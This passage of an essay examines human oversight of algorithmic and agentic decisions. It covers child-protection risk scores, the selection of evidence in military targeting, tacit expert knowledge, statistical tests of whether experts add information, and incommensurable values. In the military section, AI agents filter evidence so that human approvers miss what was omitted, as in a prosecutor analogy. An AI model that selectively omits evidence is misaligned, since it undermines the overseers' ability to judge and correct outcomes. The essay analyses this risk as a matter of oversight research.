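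This closes much of the gap between notes and forms. A system that read case notes would have the descriptions of unsafe homes that the Washington forms missed. In Colorado, it could have the caller's new allegation, and in the hotline case it could identify the new adult from a transcript even if the call taker forgot to write it down. The argument for oversight that software has only a row of numbers to work with applies to older tools.

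A system that has the text may still give some facts the wrong weight. A county could test this on past calls by giving the system the transcript and the old score, asking which facts should change the decision, and comparing its answers with those of experienced screeners and with what investigators later found. It would also have to count false alarms, since software can mistake ordinary facts for exceptions as easily as people can.

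Some information is unavailable because nobody has recorded it. A transcript contains answers only to questions that somebody asked. Software that spoke to callers could ask more questions, so this gap may also narrow, but nobody can see the child's bedroom over the telephone. Agencies sometimes make the problem worse by using a score to decide whether to look further. Under the Washington rules that Saxena and colleagues describe, investigators did not have to meet the child or the parent if the family had a low risk rating. If the rating was too low because the records were incomplete, the agency might never learn what was missing.

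Other information is available only to people with the legal authority to get it. An investigator, for example, can interview a child or ask to see inside a home. This limit is legal rather than technical, and a legislature could extend some of these powers to software. Until then, a system can at most recommend that someone investigate.

Better reading of the data would not have solved the problem in Allegheny, because a more capable system querying the same database would have received the same false zeros. An automatic monitor could have caught the fault by detecting a sudden increase in zeros across thousands of cases, probably sooner than a worker handling one call at a time. Somebody would still have to check that the monitor worked. It helped that workers in Allegheny could also get the facts from records the fault had not affected.

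Giving a system more inputs also makes it harder for the overseer to tell what its score already reflects. Suppose a caller reports a new adult in the home, which doubles the odds of harm, and a tool that reads call transcripts has already doubled them in its score. A team that believes the tool uses only last week's records will double them again and end up with four times the original odds. With the old tool, the team could assume that the score didn't reflect anything in the call. With a system that reads nearly everything, the team needs to know what it read in this case and how that affected the score.

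### When agents prepare the evidence

The Allegheny workers could still look at the original records. When AI agents gather the evidence, they may also select which parts of it a person sees. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses a standard division of automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A person can keep the authority to choose the action while software acquires and analyses all the information.

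The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this leaves almost no role for human judgement in military targeting. She examines the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and focuses on data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture. The American company Anduril sells a system called Lattice that fuses data from thousands of sensors. Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice relies on language models, but she expects armed forces to use agents built on them for data fusion. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense published a strategy that included agents for managing battles.

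These agents are attractive because they can interpret. Davidovic imagines a commander who says in plain language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software could search only for things programmers had anticipated. An agent could detect that three cameras had picked up a bit of blue matching the hostage's clothes and give a probable answer with its reasons.

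An AI agent carrying out a commander's order makes decisions that people used to make. It breaks the order into smaller goals and changes their priority as events unfold. It can send another drone to look instead of asking a person, and it may accept a less certain identification of a vehicle if it has a record of shade changing a similar vehicle's apparent colour. Programmers can write a rule about when the agent must consult someone, but a language model may still have to interpret that rule.

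Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations have a draft text that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". People want this for different reasons, including safety and knowing who is responsible. Davidovic proposes a minimum that all of them should accept, which is that a person's judgement must be an important part of the explanation of the outcome. A force chooses its targets mainly on the basis of the mission's aims and the evidence about the targets. If AI agents interpret both, she argues, the person who approves the strike no longer meets the minimum.

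She compares this person with a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video showing the suspect somewhere else. The prosecutor freely makes the final decision to bring charges, but anyone asking why an innocent person faced trial would look first at what the officer left out.

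One objection is that commanders have always depended on other people to filter information. Staff officers decide which reports to pass on, and a general who read every intercepted message would have no time to command. If relying on filtered information to make decisions empties judgement, this was true of commanders long before AI. Davidovic's own example makes the objection harder to answer, because the police officer who filters the evidence is human.

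Her best reply is that a staff officer's choices are themselves human judgement. They are part of the explanation for the strike, and the commander can ask what the officer left out and why. When an agent filters the information, no person makes those choices. Officers also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while one agent used across a whole force could leave out the same kind of fact every time.

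This reply supports a claim about the organisation as a whole, but it does not show that the commander will understand the situation less well. Overworked staff miss things, and an agent that read every report might miss fewer important ones. An army could test this by giving the same reports to its staff and to an agent and comparing what each left out.

A person can check every source behind a recommendation and still miss evidence it omits, which limits the approval step that many designers expect to keep people in control. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a coordinating agent that divides a request among specialised agents. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect weapons, and each recommendation includes a justification that the person can trace to its sources.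 Tracing the sources would expose an invented or misquoted report, but the prosecutor could have traced both of the officer's claims to good sources without discovering the video.

A person overseeing an agent needs access to evidence that the agent did not select. If they have that access and enough time to use it, Davidovic's conclusion seems too strong, because they can still change the outcome based on their own judgement. She doubts that this is possible on a battlefield, where agents process so much data that anyone overseeing them in real time would need help from another AI system. She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic, and recommends that governments stop treating human approval as a central safeguard. She would put more effort into testing, prevent the language model from operating some controls, and limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

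Staff at a child-protection hotline have more time to decide than soldiers on a battlefield. If the county used an agent to summarise each call, the supervisor could still play the recording before noon. But if the agent left out the new adult, the summary would describe a quiet household with a score of 4, and the supervisor would have no particular reason to listen to the call.

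## Tacit knowledge and how to test for it

A supervisor who did play the recording might react to something no summary would include, such as the way the caller hesitates. Unlike the arrival of a new adult, this kind of tacit knowledge can't simply be added to a form as another field.

Tacit knowledge is hard to check. A screener who has a strong hunch but cannot explain it may be using a real skill or a prejudice, and the two probably feel the same to the screener. Anyone who wants to keep people in charge because of their tacit knowledge has to show that those people have it and that a machine could not learn it too.

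### Knowing more than we can tell

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult a rule well or badly, since they have to pick one that fits the case and work out what it requires. If doing this well meant consulting another rule, they would need a further rule for that one, and so on without end, so at some point they must know how to act without consulting a rule. A county could write a manual on when to override its risk score, but its staff would still have to know how to use the manual.

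Ryle's argument shows that skill can't consist entirely of consulting rules, but it leaves open whether any particular skill can be described. For example, someone could watch a good cook who never looks at a recipe and write one based on what the cook does.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up his view in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that they rely on the details of the face while attending to the whole, and that focusing on the details can disrupt the skill, as when a pianist thinks about her fingers and stumbles. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave a physicist's rule for staying on a bicycle. When the bicycle tips, the rider steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness, for a given tilt, is inversely proportional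 to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described how such skills develop in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice driver follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver decides which of many cues matter for the journey, and a proficient one sees at once which cues matter but still thinks about what to do. An expert usually just does what works. The brothers were criticising the "expert systems" of the time, programs that engineers built by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules. They argued that an expert who has to state rules will fall back on the ones beginners learn, so a program built from those rules would never get past the competent stage.

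Long experience does not always produce this kind of expertise. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had disagreed for years about intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular and people have had a proper chance to learn its regularities. A driver who changes gear too early immediately hears the engine struggle. Hotline screeners may get no such feedback, so twenty years of screening could leave someone confident without making them much better at it.

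### Collins's three kinds

In the 1970s Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. The scientists who got a laser to work had been in contact with people who had already built one. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it has not been written down.

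Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. They keep some of it secret, and they leave out other parts because they don't realise the reader needs them or because writing everything down would take too long. For example, the hotline's screeners may all know that the nurse at one school rings only when she is seriously worried. Nobody has recorded this, but someone could do so in five minutes.

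Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. The cyclist's rule is already in writing, but people can't calculate fast enough to use it. Collins points out that if a bicycle fell over very slowly, as it would in much weaker gravity, a rider could follow the rule step by step. A machine with quick sensors and motors can follow it on Earth, so this knowledge is necessarily tacit for people but not for machines. A screener's ear for hesitation might also be somatic, since the sound may well contain a pattern that software could measure.

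Collective tacit knowledge is the kind that Collins considers unwritten by nature. To cycle through a city, a rider needs to balance and also to know how people there make eye contact and when a driver will give way, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins holds that such knowledge belongs to a society and that individuals get it by living in it. The screeners rely on it when they judge whether leaving a nine-year-old alone for an hour counts as neglect in their county. The law defines neglect, but people who know how families there live have to apply that definition.

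### Learning without rules

The strongest objection to this argument is that machines can now learn skills without being given the rules. Being unable to state a skill is a serious obstacle to programming it, but much less of one to learning it from examples. Polanyi used face recognition as an example of something people can't explain, and software now does it routinely after learning from labelled photographs. LaCroix and Bengio make the same point about translation. If a county kept its recordings and noted what investigators later found, engineers could train a system to detect whether any kind of hesitation predicts harm. Unlike the screener, the system would get feedback on thousands of calls.

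In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Hubert Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid his criticism of rule-based systems, but doubted that they would generalise as people do, because what counts as a similar case depends partly on having human needs and a human body. Collins likewise argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that a computer would have to become part of human society to master its language fully. Current language models make both positions harder to hold. They have learned from text many conventions that nobody wrote down as rules, including much of what Collins would call collective tacit knowledge. They may still lack recent conventions, or those of a community that writes little, but these are gaps in the training examples that more examples might fill.

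In *Generative AI at Work*, for example, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. About 1,300 of the agents received the assistant, which was built on a large language model and worked in real time, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. Because the introduction was staged, the researchers could compare how performance changed among agents with the assistant and among those without it.

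Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents gained only a little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an average gain of 14 percent and a gain of 34 percent among novice and low-skilled workers.

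We would expect this if the assistant was passing on the habits of the best agents, who already had them. The working paper calls the evidence for this "suggestive", which seems right, because an assistant that only found the correct help page sooner would also help beginners more than veterans. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites the study's finding that, during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it. They had apparently learned something, although automation can also cause people to lose skills.

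When an assistant is introduced in stages, the agents who get it first might have improved anyway. Random assignment removes most of this doubt, and an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba used it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that agents with an assistant identified customers' problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings. This supports the view that such tools help, but it doesn't show that they help by passing on other agents' tacit knowledge.

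*Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) reports that leading Japanese firms have begun pilot projects that use generative AI to extract workplace know-how, which they have long regarded as a competitive advantage. Where these projects rely on asking workers, they will mostly find relational knowledge, because workers can report only what they can put into words.

The customer-support result also may not apply to some decisions that need human oversight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which an individual agent has seldom met but which are common enough for the system to have learned from. The system might have no examples of something as rare as Meehl's broken leg. It is also usually clear fairly soon whether a support chat has solved the problem, while child protection has no measure of success that good.

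### Learning from cases on which experts agree

A county that trains its tool on removals ignores what its own staff know about other kinds of risk. If it trained the tool on their past decisions instead, the tool would also learn their mistakes. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose training on staff decisions only where staff agree, and on recorded outcomes everywhere else.

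Agreement is hard to measure because usually only one worker decides each call. The researchers therefore train a model to predict the workers' decisions from the recorded inputs. If the model predicts a 97 percent chance that a worker would investigate a certain kind of call, and its probabilities are accurate, then workers nearly always investigate such calls. The researchers treat predictions above 95 percent or below 5 percent as signs of possible agreement.

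A confident prediction could still reflect the habits of one person, such as a night-shift worker who handles most calls of a certain type. The researchers therefore calculate how each prediction would change if they gave slightly more weight to each worker's past decisions in turn. They keep a case if no single worker makes much difference, or if the influence is spread over several workers and is mostly in the same direction. In the cases they keep, they replace the recorded outcome with the workers' decision, then train the final model on the resulting mix of outcomes and decisions.

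De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on 46,544 calls that Allegheny County received from 2010 to 2014, before it had a tool. They judged the models partly by two outcomes that none had been trained on: whether the investigator found the allegation substantiated and whether the family was offered services. A model trained only on removals did poorly at identifying these cases. One trained only on workers' decisions did much better, but was much worse at predicting removals. The mixed model identified considerably more of these cases than the removal model and predicted removals about as well. The workers had evidently been responding to risks that removals do not capture, and the mixed model learned some of this without anyone having to explain it.

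The comparison is partly circular because the people who substantiate allegations and offer services belong to the same child-protection system as the people who screen calls. If both groups share a mistaken view of what a dangerous home looks like, both will appear to be right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that data on past decisions cannot establish whether experts agree because they are correct.

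De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated experts agreeing for a bad reason. Using records of emergency patients, they invented experts who all refused priority care to every woman. On the ranking measure on which Colorado's tool scored 0.76, the mixed model scored 0.602 and a model trained on outcomes alone scored 0.795. When only half of the invented experts behaved this way, the experts no longer agreed about women, and the mixed model scored 0.816. The method therefore filters out a prejudice held by some of the experts, but not one they all share. In the real hotline data, about 50 percent of the calls that the mixed model ranked in the top quarter involved at least one Black child, compared with 49 percent for the removal model and 40 percent of all calls. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that their method made racial disparities neither better nor worse.

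The method can learn only decisions that are predictable from the recorded inputs. If workers split 60 to 40 on calls that look alike in the database, because they are reacting to what the caller said, the model has no consistent pattern to learn. It therefore misses the part of their decisions that depends on the conversation, which may include their best judgement.

Tacit knowledge is likely to survive longest where experts respond to something that nobody records. It may also survive where cases are too rare to provide examples, where local standards have changed since the system learned them, or where nobody ever finds out which decisions were right. In that last case, the experts have had no feedback either, so they may have less tacit knowledge than they think.

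### A test of whether experts add anything

Experts can make more mistakes than an algorithm and still have information that it lacks, so comparing their accuracy can give the wrong answer about whether they know something extra. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Suppose a patient's outcome depends equally on two things, one in the records and one that only the doctor can see. An algorithm uses the recorded one precisely. The doctor sees both, but judges each only as high or low and is sometimes swayed by mood, and so may make more mistakes overall. Moods do affect real decisions. Alur and colleagues mention a study of judges in Louisiana who gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

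Their test instead compares patients who look identical to the algorithm. Let *X* be the recorded inputs, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. The test's hypothesis is that *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*, which means that once we know a patient's inputs, the expert's prediction does not help us guess the outcome. If this is false, the expert has some information that no algorithm using only those inputs could have, because any such algorithm has to give identical patients the same score.

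The researcher first finds pairs of patients with identical inputs. For each pair, the researcher tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, swaps the doctor's decisions for the two patients. Doing this for every pair creates an artificial set of decisions, and the researcher repeats the coin tosses perhaps 1,000 times to create more sets. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the inputs, the real decisions should look like one of the artificial sets. If they contain fewer errors than nearly all of those sets, luck is an unlikely explanation.

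In an invented example, a doctor admits one patient from each of eight pairs to hospital. The two patients in each pair have identical records, but only one turns out to have needed admission. The doctor chooses correctly in seven pairs. If a coin toss decided each pair instead, there would be 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. One outcome has every pair right, and eight have exactly seven right, because the mistake could be in any of the eight pairs. The probability of doing at least as well as the doctor by chance is therefore 9/256, or about 3.5 percent.

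This is reasonable evidence that the doctor saw something the records don't contain. The evidence would be much weaker if the doctor had chosen correctly in only six pairs, because random guessing would do at least that well 37 times in 256, or about 14 percent of the time. Alur and colleagues count each tie between real and shuffled decisions as better or worse at random, so their test would give about 5/256 for the doctor with seven correct pairs.

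A pair contributes evidence only if the doctor treated the two patients differently and their outcomes differed. If the doctor admitted both, swapping the decisions changes nothing. A large set of records can therefore contain little evidence.

### Emergency-room doctors and a nine-input score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. Emergency room doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine inputs: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools or has fainted. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

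The researchers counted admission as the correct decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42 percent of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it | Patients not needing it who went home |
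| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

By these figures, the score is at least as good as the doctors. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would catch nearly as many of the patients who were in danger and send home more of those who were not. The doctors were clearly trying hardest not to send home anyone at risk, so their low share of correct decisions reflects caution as well as error.

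The swapping test nevertheless showed that the doctors knew something the inputs did not capture. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the right patient. None of the 1,000 artificial sets of decisions did as well. With only 100 pairs, a swap would have changed the number of errors in six, and the doctors were right in five, which chance could plausibly explain.

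The result is strong evidence that extra information exists, but the amount may be modest. Swapping made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, presumably often because the doctors had admitted both patients. A hospital deciding how much of its doctors' time to spend on such patients would need to know how large the benefit is.

### Patients an algorithm cannot tell apart

Exact matches quickly become scarce as the number of inputs grows. In a follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided 2,893 of the same patients into groups with identical inputs. Even with nine inputs, there were 669 groups, and most contained only a handful of people, too few to show which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion.

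They therefore used a looser idea, called algorithmic indistinguishability. They choose the kind of algorithm a hospital could realistically use. A group of patients is then indistinguishable if no algorithm of that kind gives predictions that are more than weakly related to outcomes within the group. The patients' records may differ, but the algorithms can't make use of the differences. Formally, for every algorithm *f* of the chosen kind, the covariance between *f*(*X*) and *Y* within the group must lie between −α and α, where α is a small number. If the doctor's decisions track outcomes within such a group, a combined prediction should use them.

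In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients need admission. The algorithms can do no better than give everyone a 50 percent risk, so the average squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. A doctor admits 50 of the patients, including 40 of those who need it. A combined system can predict 80 percent for the patients the doctor admitted and 20 percent for the rest, which reduces the error to 0.16. Alur and colleagues prove that the reduction is at least four times the square of the covariance between the doctor's decisions and the outcomes, less a small allowance of 2α. Here the covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and four times its square is 0.09, which equals the reduction in the example.

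For the real patients, the researchers considered simple decision trees, which sort people using up to three questions about their inputs, and ended up with seven groups. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still carried information about outcomes. But when the researchers added those decisions to the predictions for 724 patients they had set aside, the average squared error fell only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

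A more selective policy used a doctor's decision only in the one group of patients where it added the most, and settled the other 86 percent of cases automatically. It admitted 53.6 percent of the patients who didn't need a bed, compared with 77 percent for the doctors. But it caught only 97.4 percent of the patients in danger, below the 99 percent minimum in clinical guidelines, and Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real use. The doctors did have extra knowledge, but it's not obvious how a hospital should use it.

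### Unspoken skill or a missing column

The test on emergency patients cannot distinguish an unspoken skill from an unrecorded fact. A doctor may have admitted the right patient because of something about how the patient looked, which would be tacit knowledge, or because the patient mentioned taking blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score omits them. If a hospital added blood thinner use to the score and the doctors' advantage disappeared, that advantage would have come only from asking about something the score left out. If the advantage remained after the hospital had added every fact the doctors could name, a tacit skill would become more plausible.

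The extra signal could even come from differences between the hospitals. If one of the three hospitals received sicker patients and also admitted people more freely, its doctors would look perceptive when its patients were compared with apparently identical ones elsewhere. Matching patients within each hospital would avoid this problem but leave fewer pairs to compare.

The test also misses some tacit skill. A doctor who weighed the nine inputs very well, but in a way no one could put into words, would treat identical patients alike and so get no credit. The test is designed this way because an algorithm with the same inputs could in principle learn to weigh them just as well, though it may not have done so yet.

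X-rays provide a cleaner example of such a skill. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared how well three radiologists and eight programs that had done well in a public competition could detect a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 images. Overall the radiologists were no better than the programs. But all eight programs reported a collapse in the same 148 images, some of them wrongly. The radiologists correctly saw no collapse in between 19 and 48 percent of those mistaken cases, although they missed between 7 and 27 percent of the real collapses. By the researchers' measure of accuracy, which counts both kinds of error, each radiologist did better on these images than every program.

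The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so an unrecorded fact about the patient can't explain their advantage. They were getting something out of the image that eight programs had failed to learn, though a better program might learn it. The "correct" answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so the programs may have lost some points for departing from habits that radiologists share.

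In another task that Alur, Raghavan and Shah examined, people looked at photographs of groups who had just tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm was right 72.2 percent of the time and the best set of guessers 67.3 percent, but the guesses still contained information the algorithm lacked. The algorithm used only 33 recorded features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it, while the guessers saw the whole picture. Their guesses might add nothing to software that could process the full photograph.

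A positive result therefore holds only for the inputs the researchers used and, in the looser version of the test, the kind of algorithm they used. A language model that reads the doctors' notes would have far more than nine inputs, and some of the doctors' advantage might vanish. Any remaining advantage would also be harder to test for, because no two patients have identical notes.

Alur and colleagues also assume that the expert's decision does not change the outcome, which would be a problem for a county testing its hotline screeners this way. The assumption is roughly true in emergency medicine, where a different specialist usually decides whether an admitted patient needs urgent treatment. But an agency will rarely remove a child from a family it has not visited, so the families that screeners choose to investigate would have more removals even if the screeners chose at random. Those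 removals would wrongly count as evidence of expertise. Counting later injuries instead could produce the opposite error, because an investigation that keeps a child safe would look unnecessary.

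## Weighing values that the criteria do not settle

Even if the hotline team learns everything it wanted to know about the new adult, its members may still disagree about what to do. An investigation might protect the child, but it would also intrude on a family that may have done nothing wrong. More facts about the household would not settle how much intrusion a given amount of protection is worth.

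Engineers usually handle such conflicts with a weighted sum. They score each option on each value, multiply each score by a weight for how much that value matters, and add up the results. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how self-driving cars choose a path this way. The software combines safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use into one score for each possible path, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear the risks of driving.

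### A compromise that no weights select

In the hotline case, the team could investigate, close the call, or send someone to offer voluntary services, as Colorado does for some families. Suppose we give each option two invented scores out of 10, one for protecting the child and one for respecting the family's privacy.

| Option | Protection | Privacy | Sum with 70% weight on protection | Sum with equal weights | Sum with 30% weight on protection |
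| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Close the call | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Offer a voluntary visit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The voluntary visit never has the highest sum, whatever the weights. If protection has weight *w* and privacy has weight 1 − *w*, the sums are 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*) for the other two options and 4 for the voluntary visit. Since *w* and 1 − *w* cannot both be below one half, one of the first two sums is always at least 5. Yet a supervisor might reasonably prefer the voluntary visit because it gives the child some protection and the family some privacy.

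A compromise can have the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, the voluntary visit would win if it scored 6 on both values. It loses at 4 because a county that tossed a coin between the two extremes would average 5 on each value over many cases. This is a good reason to reject the visit if the county cares only about totals, but the average does not help a child whom the coin toss leaves unprotected.

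Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them solves the problem, because the voluntary visit then gets 16 and the other options get 0. Adding the square roots of the scores also works, giving 4 for the visit and about 3.16 for each of the others. So the example shows only that a weighted sum is sometimes the wrong function.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result. Suppose a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose they are also consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, and continuous, so that a tiny change in an option never makes its ranking jump. Then some function gives every option a number, and one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. The numbers only have to put the options in the right order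 and, as Wang notes, don't have to measure any inner feeling.

A supervisor's ranking of options can violate continuity, for example by treating the slightest gain in safety as outweighing any loss of privacy and using privacy only to break ties. If both values can vary smoothly, no method that gives each option a single score can represent this ranking. But a computer could easily follow it by comparing safety first and then privacy, so violating continuity does not prevent automation.

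A more serious doubt is whether a complete ranking of the options exists before somebody decides the case. Debreu's theorem assumes someone already has one. If the supervisor did, engineers could in principle find a function that matches it, however subtle the ranking was.

### Neither better nor equally good

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the law firm raises its offer slightly, the person may be just as undecided as before. The careers therefore can't have been exactly equal, because then any improvement to one would have made it the better choice.

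Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. They often call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. In the hotline case, suppose the team thinks neither investigating nor closing the call is better, and then learns that the investigator could come in an unmarked car. That would be better for the family, but it might not settle the choice. If the team's preferences have this gap, they are incomplete and Debreu's theorem does not apply to them.

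Some philosophers use "incommensurable" in a weaker sense. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves it for values that share no unit of measurement, and points out that we may still be able to rank things without one. Most people would put saving a child's life above sparing a family an awkward morning, although they couldn't say how many awkward mornings equal a life. In a column for the New Statesman (2021), Chang criticised AI for treating values as quantities, like length or weight. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, replied that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, just as people do. The lack of a common unit doesn't by itself rule out a formal objective, because a function can record a ranking without one, but a gap in the ranking is a bigger problem.

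Ruth Chang thinks that we can compare the two careers despite the gap. She calls them "on a par", a relation she adds to better, worse and equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out her argument, which compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with that last sculptor. Chang argues that one small step along the line cannot make a comparison impossible, so we must be able to compare Mozart with every sculptor, including Michelangelo. Some critics distrust this reasoning because it resembles the puzzle in which removing one hair never makes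 a man bald.

### Making a commitment

Chang also thinks that when the reasons people already have don't favour either option, they can commit to one, and the commitment gives them a new reason to choose it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of choosing a partner. Committing to Harry makes him the best person for you to spend your life with, but if you only drift into a relationship with him, he is still on a par with Tom or Dick.

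Commitment also guards against harmful indecision. Suppose a musician leaves a good orchestra for a law career that is on a par with it, then leaves that for a slightly worse orchestra. Each move looks reasonable by itself, but the musician ends up with a worse version of their original job. Someone who had committed to the first orchestra would have a reason to stay. A county that kept switching between strict and lenient screening could end up worse off in the same way.

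In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices, which she defines as choices between options that are on a par, so that people can make them. She holds that tossing a coin would be wrong in such cases, though it would be acceptable if the options could not be compared at all. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that forcing a ranking on such options distorts our values, and that a system acting on the distortion at scale is misaligned. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) agree that robots lack the power to create reasons by committing. They add that parity would be especially difficult for robots because it doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. For example, a legal career can be on a par with a career in music, and the music career on a par with a better-paid version of the legal career, but the two legal careers are not on a par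 with each other.

Chang's account fits decisions about one's own life better than decisions about other people. You may commit to Harry for reasons that nobody else shares. But if one hotline supervisor commits to protecting children and another to leaving families alone, similar families will be treated differently depending on who is on duty. The county would do better to make one commitment publicly and have every supervisor follow it, and engineers could then write it into the system. So even if Chang is right about hard choices, her view is a stronger reason for people to make the county's commitment than for them to make a new one on every call.

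### Ignorance or vagueness

Other philosophers think the small-improvement argument shows only that the chooser is ignorant. One career might be better for Raz's chooser, who doesn't know which. A slightly higher salary would not settle the choice for someone whose uncertainty about the two careers is much larger than the difference in pay. Wang thinks this can't explain every hard choice, and uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The choice would still seem hard if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would manage without him. Defenders of the ignorance view can reply that he would still not know how much each consequence matters.

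Another explanation is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. "Better" may also have borderline cases. If it does, a slight improvement to the legal career could leave the comparison borderline, just as a balding man can gain one hair and remain a borderline case. The philosopher John Broome has argued that vagueness and incommensurability can't exist together, so we should accept vagueness, which we already know exists. His argument depends on a principle about comparisons to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples.

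What the county should do depends on which explanation is right. If the difficulty comes from ignorance, the team should look for more evidence, and a better system might find the answer. If it comes from vagueness, the county can choose a more precise standard, as a legislature picks an exact age for adulthood. If the options are on a par, somebody has to commit to one. In all three cases the county could write down its answer afterwards, but the explanations differ on whether an answer existed for a designer to write down before someone made the decision.

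### Can software recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise incommensurable options because their designers build them to optimise. If a system gives every option a single number, any two options are either ranked or equal. Pareto optimisation, an alternative, removes only options that are worse than another on some value and no better on any. In the hotline example it would keep all three options, since each is better than each of the others on some value. But it can also keep several options when the choice is easy. Suppose instead that investigating scores 10 on protection and 0 on privacy, while closing the call scores 0 on protection and 2 on privacy. Most people would investigate, but the method would keep both options. An overseer who had to settle every case where more than one option remained would therefore decide many easy ones.

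The weighted sum works better if the county accepts any weight on protection between 40 and 60 percent, rather than choosing one, and has the system recommend an option only if it wins at every weight in that range. In the original example, investigating scores 4 at the lower end and 6 at the upper end, while closing the call scores 6 and then 4. Neither wins at every weight, so the system passes the case to a person. If the unmarked car raises the privacy score of an investigation from 0 to 0.5, investigating scores 4.3 and 6.2. It still loses at the lower end, so the small improvement does not decide the case, just as in Raz's example. In the easier case, investigating wins by 4 to 1.2 at the lower end and by 6 to 0.8 at the upper end, so the system would recommend it.

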